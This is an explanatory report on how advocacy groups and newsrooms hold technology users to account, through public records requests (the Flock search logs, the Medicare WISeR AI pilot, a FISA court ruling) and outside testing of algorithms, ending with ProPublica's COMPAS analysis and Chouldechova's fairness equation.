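# How civil society groups and investigative journalists hold technology to account, and what they need to succeed

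## Who the outside watchdogs are and why regulators need them

Courts, regulators and legislatures can make a technology company or a government agency change what it does, but much of what they learn about harmful or unlawful uses of technology comes from outsiders. These outsiders are advocacy groups, university laboratories and newsrooms that obtain documents, test products, interview the people affected and publish what they find. They cannot fine a company, ban a product or order an agency to switch a system off. In the United States, the best-known advocacy groups in this field are the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and two of the most prominent newsrooms are ProPublica and The Markup.

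### Accountability as a chain

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the loose sense of good conduct that people often give the word. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone is therefore not enough, because a company can publish a great deal about its software without anyone who has power over the company ever questioning it.

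Outsiders hold a company to account in four steps: somebody gets information about its conduct, somebody makes it public, a forum takes the matter up, and a consequence follows. Advocates and journalists control only the first two steps, and the first only as far as the law and the company's secrecy allow. For the other two, they need a judge, a regulator, a legislature, or a customer whose business the company needs. Some official bodies are in much the same position. Bovens points to ombudsmen and chambers of audit, which can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually depend on parliament for enforcement.

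Bovens uses the word "forum" more broadly than this report does. He allows that a journalist can be one, and he counts bad publicity as a consequence, citing the former European commissioner Edith Cresson, whose public image and career fell apart because of it. Companies do sometimes drop a product after a damaging story. But they can also choose to wait out the embarrassment, which they can't do with a court order, so it is useful to reserve "forum" for bodies that can impose the consequence themselves.

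Early discrimination testing shows what outsiders can do when no such body exists. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how American civic groups and researchers worked together in the 1940s and 1950s to measure how often discrimination occurred. No statute yet protected the civil rights at issue, so the groups relied on persuasion, sometimes meeting the organisations they had studied to discuss the results. By the 1970s there were civil rights statutes to enforce, and the federal housing department sponsored large studies in which real people went through the process of looking for a home. The studies found discrimination against Black renters and buyers, and these findings influenced federal policy.

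In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue that a regulator that deals only with the companies it oversees tends to move towards their priorities, particularly when the companies carry out the required assessments themselves. They would add the public as a third party, with a right to see the assessments and to challenge the regulator's judgement, usually in court. Environmental impact assessments already work this way. On this view, the watchdogs watch the regulator as well as the company.

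### The organisations

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990, brings lawsuits, analyses policy, organises supporters and writes software. EFF's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 46 amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted to a court by someone outside the case, and about 4 million active users of Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks trackers. Individual donors provide most of EFF's money, about 60% in the year it cites to prospective supporters. Foundations and some companies also contribute.

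EPIC, a research centre in Washington, followed in 1994. EPIC's *Press Kit* describes the centre's work as public education, litigation and advocacy on privacy and civil liberties, and says the centre accepts no corporate or government sponsorship. The ACLU was founded in 1920, and technology is only one part of its work. Its money comes mainly from members and donors. It works mainly through lawsuits, which it supports with public records requests and its own statistical tests of systems such as facial recognition and welfare algorithms.

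The Citizen Lab, based at the University of Toronto since 2001, does more technical work, funded largely by research grants. Its staff examine apps, code and the phones of politicians and activists for security holes and spyware.

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom in New York, began publishing in 2008 and covers many subjects besides technology. Its 2016 investigation of software that scores criminal defendants became a model for later tests of algorithms. The Markup began publishing in 2020 to cover only technology, and in 2024 it became part of CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California. Both newsrooms build their own data-collection tools and get funding from foundations and private donors, according to *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of who tests AI systems, how, and with what effect.

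### Why regulators miss things

One obstacle to regulators doing this work themselves is that companies know more than they do. Metcalf and colleagues write that developers have close to a monopoly on information about how their systems work, and that trade secret law helps them keep it. Requiring documentation solves only part of the problem, because developers do most of the documenting and so choose which features and effects to record.

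Developers also have a reason not to investigate harm too closely. The law can hold a company liable for failing to act on dangers it knew of or could have foreseen, so an internal study that finds harm creates a legal risk that the company would avoid by not looking. Metcalf and colleagues draw a comparison with the tobacco companies, which knew the health risks of smoking, hid that knowledge, and commissioned skewed research that made it harder for smokers to win in court. A regulator who relies only on a company's own files will learn mostly about the harms the company was willing to investigate.

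The people harmed are poorly placed to fill the gap. Someone rejected for a job by an automated system sees only their own rejection, and may not know that software was involved. Only somebody who has collected many cases can see whether the system rejects people of one race or age more often. The law also tends to treat each case separately. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of a police facial recognition system that causes more false arrests among minorities because its data is racially biased. Each person wrongly arrested can seek a remedy for that arrest, but none has a legal way to demand that the developer discard the biased data.

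Oversight is hard to fund because it is what economists call a public good, something people can enjoy without having contributed to it. Cameron and Gordon (2021) argue in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that voters who study what politicians do provide a service to voters who do not, and that too few people may bother because they can free-ride on others. Similarly, if a newsroom spends a year testing an insurer's pricing formula and the insurer corrects it, every customer gains, including those who have never heard of the newsroom, but the newsroom cannot charge them for the benefit. This is probably the main reason nearly all the watchdogs are nonprofits that depend on gifts and grants.

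### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives a long-standing account of how officials use outsiders. It distinguishes two ways the US Congress supervises federal agencies, and *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) quotes its definitions. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative, hoping to find violations and discourage others. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse the agency of departing from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. This is like a city putting alarm boxes on street corners instead of sending firefighters out to sniff for smoke. Laws that open government records and rights to sue are both alarm boxes in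 this sense.

McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mostly on alarms, and they thought this sensible, since the people who raise them do most of the work of watching. An agency that expects someone to raise the alarm also has a reason to behave. But Johnson cites 1990 data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach showing that later Congresses patrolled more than they answered alarms, at least in domestic policy. Aberbach thought this was because voters had grown disenchanted with government and wanted existing programmes to work better, which gave members of Congress a reason to look for faults themselves.

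Outside watchdogs can alert regulators only to problems they can see. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) shows what happens when almost nobody outside can see them. It examines congressional oversight of the intelligence agencies, where secrecy keeps out the reporters, interest groups and academics who follow most of the federal government. "Intelligence is a black box," Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Grossman and Simon. He contrasted it with Walter Reed, a military hospital where journalists from *The Washington Post* raised the alarm about failings and the responsible departments had not. The National Security Agency's monitoring of international calls and emails without warrants came to light through a leak to *The New York Times*, which published the story in December 2005. Classification rules had prevented members of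 Congress from rousing public opinion on their own.

Commercial software is less closed than a spy agency, since its users at least see what it does to them. But outsiders can usually learn only what the developer discloses and what they can infer from the system's outputs. The fire-alarm model assumes that information about a harm will reach someone with a motive to report it, but with a proprietary scoring system, someone generally has to investigate to find that information.

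The people who raise alarms also have interests of their own. Cameron and Gordon review two studies of this problem. In Canice Prendergast's 2003 analysis of public agencies, clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when the official grants one by mistake, just as students protest only grades that are too low. An overseer who relies on complaints alone will hear about only one kind of error. A 2014 study of American courts by Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and John Kastellec found that a judge who dissents too readily, hoping a higher court will step in, may teach that court to ignore the dissents, a "boy who cried wolf" problem.

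Cameron and Gordon's model concerns elections, and they conclude that alarms from activists suffer from much the same biases. They also find that alarms from an incumbent's challenger can be very informative if voters can check the facts with almost no effort; otherwise the incumbent can dismiss the charge as fake. They therefore argue for fact-checking and investigative journalism. Regulators differ from voters, but one with few staff seems likely to respond similarly and act sooner on a complaint that comes with documents or a test its staff can repeat.

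### Auditors and advocates

Companies also pay for examinations of their own systems, which are easily confused with the watchdogs' work. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contractual relationship with the organisation it examines, and external if it has none. A consulting firm that a company pays to check its hiring software is therefore an internal auditor, even though the firm's staff work elsewhere.

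Internal auditors work under contract to the company, so they can often examine a system before its release, using documents and data that outsiders won't see. In return, the company may set the scope of the work and decide how much of it to make public. External auditors choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they struggle to get information, and the company can attack their methods or retaliate against them. Regulators and others who hold the company to account may therefore get better evidence from an internal audit, but on a narrower question. An external audit may address the question that matters to the public, but it may have to do so without inside access.

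Journalists and advocates are both external auditors, but they have different aims. Reporters at ProPublica and The Markup often start from a tip, so the system they investigate is usually already in use and may already have done harm. They try to establish what happened and publish it, and they leave any legal or regulatory response to others. Advocacy groups generally act for the people harmed and want a particular result, such as a ban, a new law or compensation for a client. They pursue it by becoming a party to a lawsuit or filing a complaint.

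Civil society groups and investigative journalists each have strengths that the other lacks. Birhane and colleagues judge that civil society groups are experienced in communication and campaigning but sometimes lack the technical capacity for complex statistics, while The Markup's audits were often more thorough and easier to reproduce than some academic studies. Advocates' open commitment to one side also invites suspicion of bias, as Cameron and Gordon describe, so advocates benefit when a newsroom with no client in the dispute reaches the same finding.

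Both kinds of watchdog depend on a few legal procedures. A public records request is a legal demand for government documents under a freedom of information law, such as the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). These laws mostly don't cover private companies, but a request may still obtain a company's contracts and correspondence with an agency. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. It can be used against private companies, but only after someone sues. In US federal courts, whoever sues must have standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own, so an advocacy group that has found a harmful system may still have to find someone the system has harmed. A consent order is a settlement with a regulator that binds a company's later conduct, with penalties for violations.

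## Public records: getting documents out of government

Government agencies use much of the technology that watchdogs worry about, and they create paperwork when they buy it. A police department that leases cameras will have a contract, invoices, a user manual and emails with the vendor's sales staff. A public records request can reach all of these unless the agency can cite an exemption, a legal ground for withholding a document. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only federal agencies. Each state has its own law for state and local bodies, with its own deadlines and exemptions, and a few states let agencies refuse requests from people who live elsewhere.

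### From request to release

Requesters first have to learn that a system exists. Few agencies publish a full list of the software they use to make decisions, and even New York City's official task force on automated decisions struggled to get one from the city. Requesters look for clues in calls for bids, budgets, council minutes, vendors' press releases and the logs that many agencies keep of other people's records requests.

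The next step is to word the request, and EFF's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) is a good model. EFF sent it on 29 January to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. CMS had just launched a pilot called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to review doctors' requests for advance approval of certain treatments. EFF asked for 14 kinds of record and took many of the descriptions from CMS's own publications. For example, CMS had written that it would judge applicants "against standardized criteria", so EFF asked for the criteria and cited the page. It named the six companies whose agreements it wanted. For two items, EFF used CMS's request logs to ask for whatever the agency had produced for a healthcare company and a law firm that had filed requests the previous autumn. An official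 can't easily reply that a request this specific is too vague to search for.

In the letter, EFF also claimed news media status, citing a newsletter with more than 580,000 subscribers. Federal agencies can charge commercial requesters for searching, reviewing and copying, but news organisations pay only for copying, and the agency must waive that fee too if disclosure serves the public interest. EFF asked for expedited processing as well, a faster queue for requests where the public urgently needs to know what the government is doing. An agency has ten calendar days to decide whether a request qualifies.

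The agency has 20 working days to answer a request by saying what it will release and what it will withhold, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. Of FOIA's nine exemptions, those that matter most for technology protect classified information, trade secrets and confidential business information, internal deliberations, personal privacy, and police techniques that criminals could exploit if they knew of them. An exemption often covers only part of a document, and the agency must then black out that part and release the rest.

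A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first. In court, the agency has to justify everything it withholds, usually by listing the documents and the exemption it claims for each, and the judge decides without deferring to the agency. Many of these suits are about delay, and the requester gets a schedule for the agency to release pages in batches.

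Most watchdogs then post the documents online with their own account of them, so readers can check the claims and other newsrooms can look for stories the first requester missed.

### What the documents can prove

The documents worth asking for differ in what they can establish.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | What the agency bought, how the vendor earns its money, who may use the data | Whether anyone keeps to the terms |
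| Audit log | Who used the system, when, and for what stated reason | Whether the stated reason was true |
| Validation study | How accurate the system was on a given group of people | Whether it works as well elsewhere, or whether the vendor chose a flattering test |
| Training slides and manuals | What the agency teaches its staff to do with the system | What staff actually do |
| Emails with the vendor | What officials knew and when, and what the vendor promised | Whether the vendor's promises were accurate |

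Some requests produce raw data that outsiders can analyse. ProPublica's 2016 test of COMPAS, software that scored criminal defendants, used scores that a Florida sheriff's office had released.

### The Flock search logs

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, supplies police with cameras that photograph every passing car and upload the licence plate, make, colour, time and place to a searchable database. Agencies can share their cameras with one another, and many share them nationally, so an officer in Texas can search images from Illinois. The officer has to type a reason for each search. Flock logs the search, and each agency can get a log of outside searches that included its cameras.

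One small department therefore held evidence about police across the country. Researchers who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation requested the log from the police in Danville, Illinois, and shared it with 404 Media, a technology news site. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, published in May 2025, reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for the federal government or with a possible immigration purpose. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local officers. In statements to the reporters, some police and sheriffs' departments described the searches as informal favours. Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide* reported that the log ran from June 2024 to early May 2025 and that Illinois law forbids using plate-reader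 data for immigration enforcement.

Others soon used the same file. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety's license plate readers used for immigration enforcement* (2025) identified five police agencies around Atlanta whose searches of the network included terms related to ICE. 404 Media later requested records in California, and its *California Cops Investigate 'Immigration Protest' With AI-Camera System* reported that police there were illegally sharing plate data with out-of-state agencies, some of which ran searches for ICE.

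EFF then did the same on a much larger scale, using its own records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38. In a separate analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotypes or slurs about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning any crime.

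The logs are better evidence that such searches happened than of how common they were. Hundreds of searches out of 12 million is a tiny share, and Flock Safety's *Does Flock Enable Mass Surveillance?* dismisses them as isolated instances. Some had a legitimate purpose. EFF found officers investigating threats against protesters, and it accepts that other searches may have concerned real crimes. But EFF could count only the searches in which an officer had typed a revealing word. For about a fifth of all searches, officers gave only a vague reason such as "investigation" or "suspect", so nobody can tell from the log what those searches were for.

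An abortion case in Texas shows how a second set of records can establish why police ran a search when the log alone can't. An official in Johnson County had run two searches with the note "had an abortion, search for female", and one of them reached 83,345 cameras. Police said they were looking for a missing person. In October 2025, EFF obtained documents from the investigation, which showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a fetus, logged evidence that the woman had ended her own pregnancy, and asked prosecutors about possible charges.

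Flock first responded that each community should decide how to use its cameras and that the company encouraged strong auditing, Common Dreams reported. Under pressure, it later announced limits on where data could go and how long agencies could keep it, paused the Border Patrol's access, and said officers would have to select a specific crime before searching. EFF expects some officers to pick a crime just to get past the prompt.

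Two members of Congress opened an inquiry into Flock, and the Illinois secretary of state began an audit over access that the company had given US Customs and Border Protection, contrary to state law. Austin, Evanston and Eugene cancelled their contracts or declined to renew them after local campaigns that drew on the records. In November 2025, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose over warrantless searches. Much of this account comes from EFF, which has a reason to credit its own research, but the Illinois audit and the congressional inquiry both concerned the kind of conduct the records had exposed.

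In 2026, further records requests tested whether the reforms worked. Flock now stated flatly on its website that it did not work with ICE. But 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reported, from records the outlet had obtained, that as of the end of January thousands of agencies were still sharing camera data with Florida's wildlife police, who were running searches for ICE. In May, EFF published an analysis of millions of searches and concluded that police used the network for purposes far removed from specific criminal investigations. By June, some cities were covering their cameras with rubbish bags, according to Techdirt's *Flock stories*. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) described governments scrambling to control cameras they had rushed to install, with measures including statewide bans.

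Not all of the backlash came from the records. The doorbell-camera company Ring ended its partnership with Flock in February after a public outcry over a Super Bowl advertisement.

The ACLU of Northern California got a faster result in 2016 with records about Geofeedia, which sold police a tool for monitoring social media. The ACLU had requested records from 63 California law enforcement agencies. The emails and marketing material it received showed that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were supplying Geofeedia with users' posts, and that Geofeedia was promoting its product as a way to monitor protests. Facebook and Instagram cut off the data in September, before the ACLU published its findings, and Twitter did so on 11 October, the day of publication. Geofeedia laid off about half its staff the next month.

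The two cases differ mainly in who could stop the practice. Geofeedia depended on data from a few companies that cared about their public reputation, and each could cut off its data with a single decision. Flock has thousands of police customers, so campaigners have had to persuade one council or legislature at a time.

### Where requests fail

The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how well records laws work for algorithms in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They filed 42 requests in 23 states about six programs that government bodies used to predict, for example, where crime would occur, which defendants would miss court and which children were at risk of abuse. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it.

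Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies often had no useful records, which they considered a bigger problem than excessive claims of trade secrecy. In these cases, the agency had never written down what it wanted the algorithm to achieve or checked how well it performed, and it had not required the vendor to explain the design. Records laws give access only to existing documents and usually don't require agencies to create new ones. Brauneis and Goodman therefore wanted governments to demand documentation from vendors when signing contracts. They also argued that the public can learn most of what it needs without seeing the source code.

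In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold companies' information. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. For decades, most courts had let agencies withhold such business information only if its release was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement, and information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

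A vendor can meet the first condition by keeping its technical documents to itself, and a secrecy clause in the contract may help it meet the second. Such clauses also hinder disclosure under state laws, even though an agency generally can't sign away its legal duty to disclose. Several courts told Brauneis and Goodman that they couldn't release material about a tool for assessing defendants because of their agreements with the foundation that had developed it.

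Requesters still have several options after the *Argus Leader* ruling. It governs the federal FOIA, and states can apply stricter tests for withholding records. Congress also amended FOIA in 2016 so that agencies must reasonably foresee harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, although judges disagree about how much this adds when a company's secrets are involved. And the exemption covers information the government obtained from someone else, so an agency can't readily use it to withhold its own audit findings or internal complaints about a vendor. Requesters are often better off asking for those records than for the vendor's code.

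Fees and delay stop other requests without any formal refusal. Some states let agencies charge for staff time, and an estimate of several thousand dollars can make a small newsroom give up. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates requests for journalists, documents federal delays in *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier, and the backlog reached an all-time high. The Justice Department had counted about 267,000 overdue requests a year before. At the Department of Education, a simple request took 171 days on average. Marshall writes that many reporters now use FOIA only for book-length projects.

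Some requesters get no records until they sue, and sometimes not even then. American Oversight, a watchdog group, asked five federal agencies for contracts, policies and communications about their use of Palantir's data tools. None produced any records, and in April 2026 the group sued all five.

Agencies have legitimate reasons for some of this. A company that expects competitors to read its bid may not bid, or may tell the agency less. Fraudsters could use the exact rules of a fraud-detection system to avoid it. Police search logs can contain the licence plates of suspects, victims and people who have done nothing wrong, so publishing them in full would repeat the privacy harm that the watchdogs object to. But these reasons mostly justify blacking out particular details. They seldom justify withholding a contract's payment terms or a validation study's error rate. EFF could do its protest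 analysis with only the agency names, dates and stated reasons for the searches.

The complaint about workload is also partly fair. Marshall describes a smaller federal workforce handling more requests and far more stored records. He accepts that AI could help with routine tasks such as acknowledging requests and removing duplicate files, but he considers it much riskier to let software make the central decisions the law requires. Still, the backlog is partly a political choice, because Congress and the agencies decide how many people do this work.

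### Two lawsuits against the clock

A document loses much of its value if it arrives after the decision it bears on, so requesters sometimes sue mainly to get it in time. EFF's Medicare request led to such a lawsuit. Healthcare Dive reported that CMS acknowledged the request in February but released nothing, and the 20-working-day deadline passed. On 25 March 2026, EFF filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), asking a federal court to order the release.

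In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages that the suit had produced. The companies were supposed to answer doctors within 72 hours, but internal status reports showed that they often missed this deadline and that one request had waited 83 days. Two of the companies together had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. The payment terms were perhaps the most important find. CMS pays the companies for requests they deny, unless the patient wins on appeal. It had told the public that it guarded against wrongful denials by tying pay to quality scores, but according to its own guide, a low score cut the payment by only 5 to 10%. The trade press covered the story within days, including in *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot* (Muoio, 2026).

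*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October. These included letters in which CMS itself challenged four of the six companies between January and March. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS told one company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. It questioned another's pattern of denials and threatened to withhold payment from a third. Two of the companies replied in writing, and both largely blamed a rushed start.

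Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The September release included doctors' complaints that patients had waited in pain, but those came from a feedback form about a single company. The records also contain little information about the AI. EFF had asked for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented information, but its early-December list of released documents mentions none. CMS may not have released the tests yet, or may be withholding them. The tests may also not exist, and Brauneis and Goodman encountered nonexistent records more often than any other problem.

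EFF published its first batch of records in September, too late for an important Senate vote. In July, senators had voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. Earlier publication might not have changed the result, but senators debated the programme before the agency's warnings to its own contractors were public. The records are in time for the next decision about the programme's funding. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would bar federal money for WISeR. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that kept the programme running. That law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the money.

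EPIC's suit seeks a single document on an even tighter timetable. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, had approved it in March for another year, until 17 March 2027. Senator Ron Wyden says the court's ruling "found major compliance problems". According to *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which relays reporting by *WIRED*, the court objected to search filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals and written justifications that the law requires.

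The law gave the government 180 days to declassify the FISA Court ruling, but it missed the 13 September deadline. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported the lapse later that month. EPIC requested the ruling from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on 7 October. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) uses EPIC's complaint to describe what happened next. The office granted expedited processing on 15 October, then left two enquiries from EPIC unanswered. EPIC sued on 24 November, and the ruling was still secret four days later.

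The government's case for secrecy is stronger here than in the Medicare suit, because a surveillance ruling may describe methods that foreign targets could learn to avoid. But Congress weighed that concern when it required publication, and the law lets the government black out sensitive passages.

Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets on 3 January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Advocacy groups oppose the plan and want to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' messages. Wyden said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. Congress had not settled whether the defence bill would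 include the renewal as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). FOIA normally gives an agency 30 days to answer a complaint like EPIC's, so the government's reply may not be due until the last week of December, and Congress could vote before then.

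## Testing a system from the outside

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a system by comparing its inputs with its outputs, even when public records contain no test of its accuracy, as with EFF's Medicare documents.

### The main designs

Outsiders can study how a system treats real people, or they can feed it artificial cases to find out what makes it treat people differently. The first approach usually means obtaining and statistically analyzing records of the system's past decisions and, if possible, of what later happened to the people concerned. The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) describes an investigation of Navigate, software that predicts which students are unlikely to graduate in their chosen subject. Documents that the reporter, Todd Feathers, obtained from four large American universities showed that the software used race as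 a predictor and rated Black students high risk at up to four times the rate of white students. Texas A&M, one of the four, dropped race from its model within weeks.

Records can reveal the size of a disparity in real use, but seldom its cause, because race is correlated with income, schooling and much else. Testers can isolate the cause by submitting paired inputs that differ in only one trait. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. About one in ten résumés with white-sounding names got a reply, compared with about one in fifteen with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference.

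This kind of test is easy to run on software, because a tester can submit the same application a thousand times and change only the age. But the tester learns only about the trait they varied. A lender's software might ignore race and still penalise people from the neighbourhoods where most Black applicants live, and a test that changed the applicant's race but kept the address the same would not detect this.

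Scraping means using a program to collect large numbers of web pages. For a 2022 investigation, The Markup used it to look up more than 800,000 internet offers from four American providers, address by address, in 38 cities. All four routinely charged the same price for fast connections in some neighbourhoods and very slow ones in others, and poorer areas tended to get the slow ones. No single customer could have seen this pattern. Scraping shows what a company offers, but not who accepts it or how the company chose the offer.

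When a system responds to a user's identity and history, testers can create accounts and control what those accounts do. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2015 that they had run 1,000 automated browsers, told Google that half the users were men and half women, and sent them all to job sites. Google then showed an advertisement for an executive career coaching service 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women. The declared gender must have caused the difference, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the advertiser had asked for men or Google's system had learned to favour them. Testers can also pose as advertisers, as ProPublica did when it bought a Facebook housing advertisement that excluded people by ethnicity. Fake accounts and scraping often violate a website's terms, which can create legal risks for the tester.

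Artificial accounts may behave quite unlike people, so some investigations use data donation, in which real users pass on what a platform showed them. The Markup paid a panel of Facebook users to install a browser that recorded their feeds, and in January 2021 it reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups to them after promising to stop. Without the panel, only Facebook could have checked whether it had kept this promise. However, people willing to share their feeds may differ from other users, and a panel large enough to show that a platform broke a promise may still be too small to estimate how often something happens.

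### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

The best-known analysis of obtained records is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to offend again. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept its formula secret. Officials used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and in some places judges saw them at sentencing.

Few people had checked such scores independently. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk tools, which found that each had typically been tested only once or twice, often by its own developers. Eric Holder, as attorney general, had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether the tools were biased, but the commission told ProPublica it was not doing so. Julia Angwin, who led ProPublica's investigation, later wrote in The Markup that it took two years.

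*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle with a friend and tried to ride off. COMPAS rated her high risk, but gave a low score to a 41-year-old white man who had been to prison for armed robbery and was now accused of shoplifting tools worth about as much as the bicycle. Two years later, the man was back in prison and Borden had faced no new charges. Because a reporter can find two striking cases in almost any system, the investigation depended on the records of thousands of other defendants.

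The team chose Broward County, Florida, because it was a large user of COMPAS and Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, added jail and prison records, and matched these to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found that just under 4% were wrongly matched.

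The reporters counted someone as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years that led to a jail booking. They chose two years because Northpointe's own guide said the score predicted a new offence within that period. They left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes committed before the assessment. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated everyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged.

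The main comparison covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

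The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but were wrongly flagged. For Black defendants, this was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated low risk, and it was higher for white defendants. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rate fell for both groups, to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates grew.

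COMPAS was not very accurate for anyone. Its rating matched the outcome for about 65% of defendants. The separate score for violent crime did worse, and only one in five of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offence.

COMPAS did not use race as an input, so a tester with access to the software could not have found the racial gap by changing a defendant's race and rerunning the software. But the questionnaire asked about things such as criminal history, which differ on average between Black and white Americans for many reasons, including how police patrol.

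### How both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It pointed to the last line of the table, which shows that Black and white defendants flagged by COMPAS reoffended at about the same rate. Statisticians call this rate the positive predictive value, and they call its equality between groups predictive parity. In a separate response, three other researchers showed that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates across the scale, so a judge could read a 7 the same way for either group.

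Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible and that the second helps to explain the first. Four quantities in any group always satisfy this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. The base rate, p, is the share of the whole group that reoffends.

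The equation follows from counting people. Out of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the score wrongly flags pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV people. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The three terms on the right are 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. Northpointe based its defence on the middle term, which is a little lower for Black defendants, so the gap in false positives comes from the other two terms.

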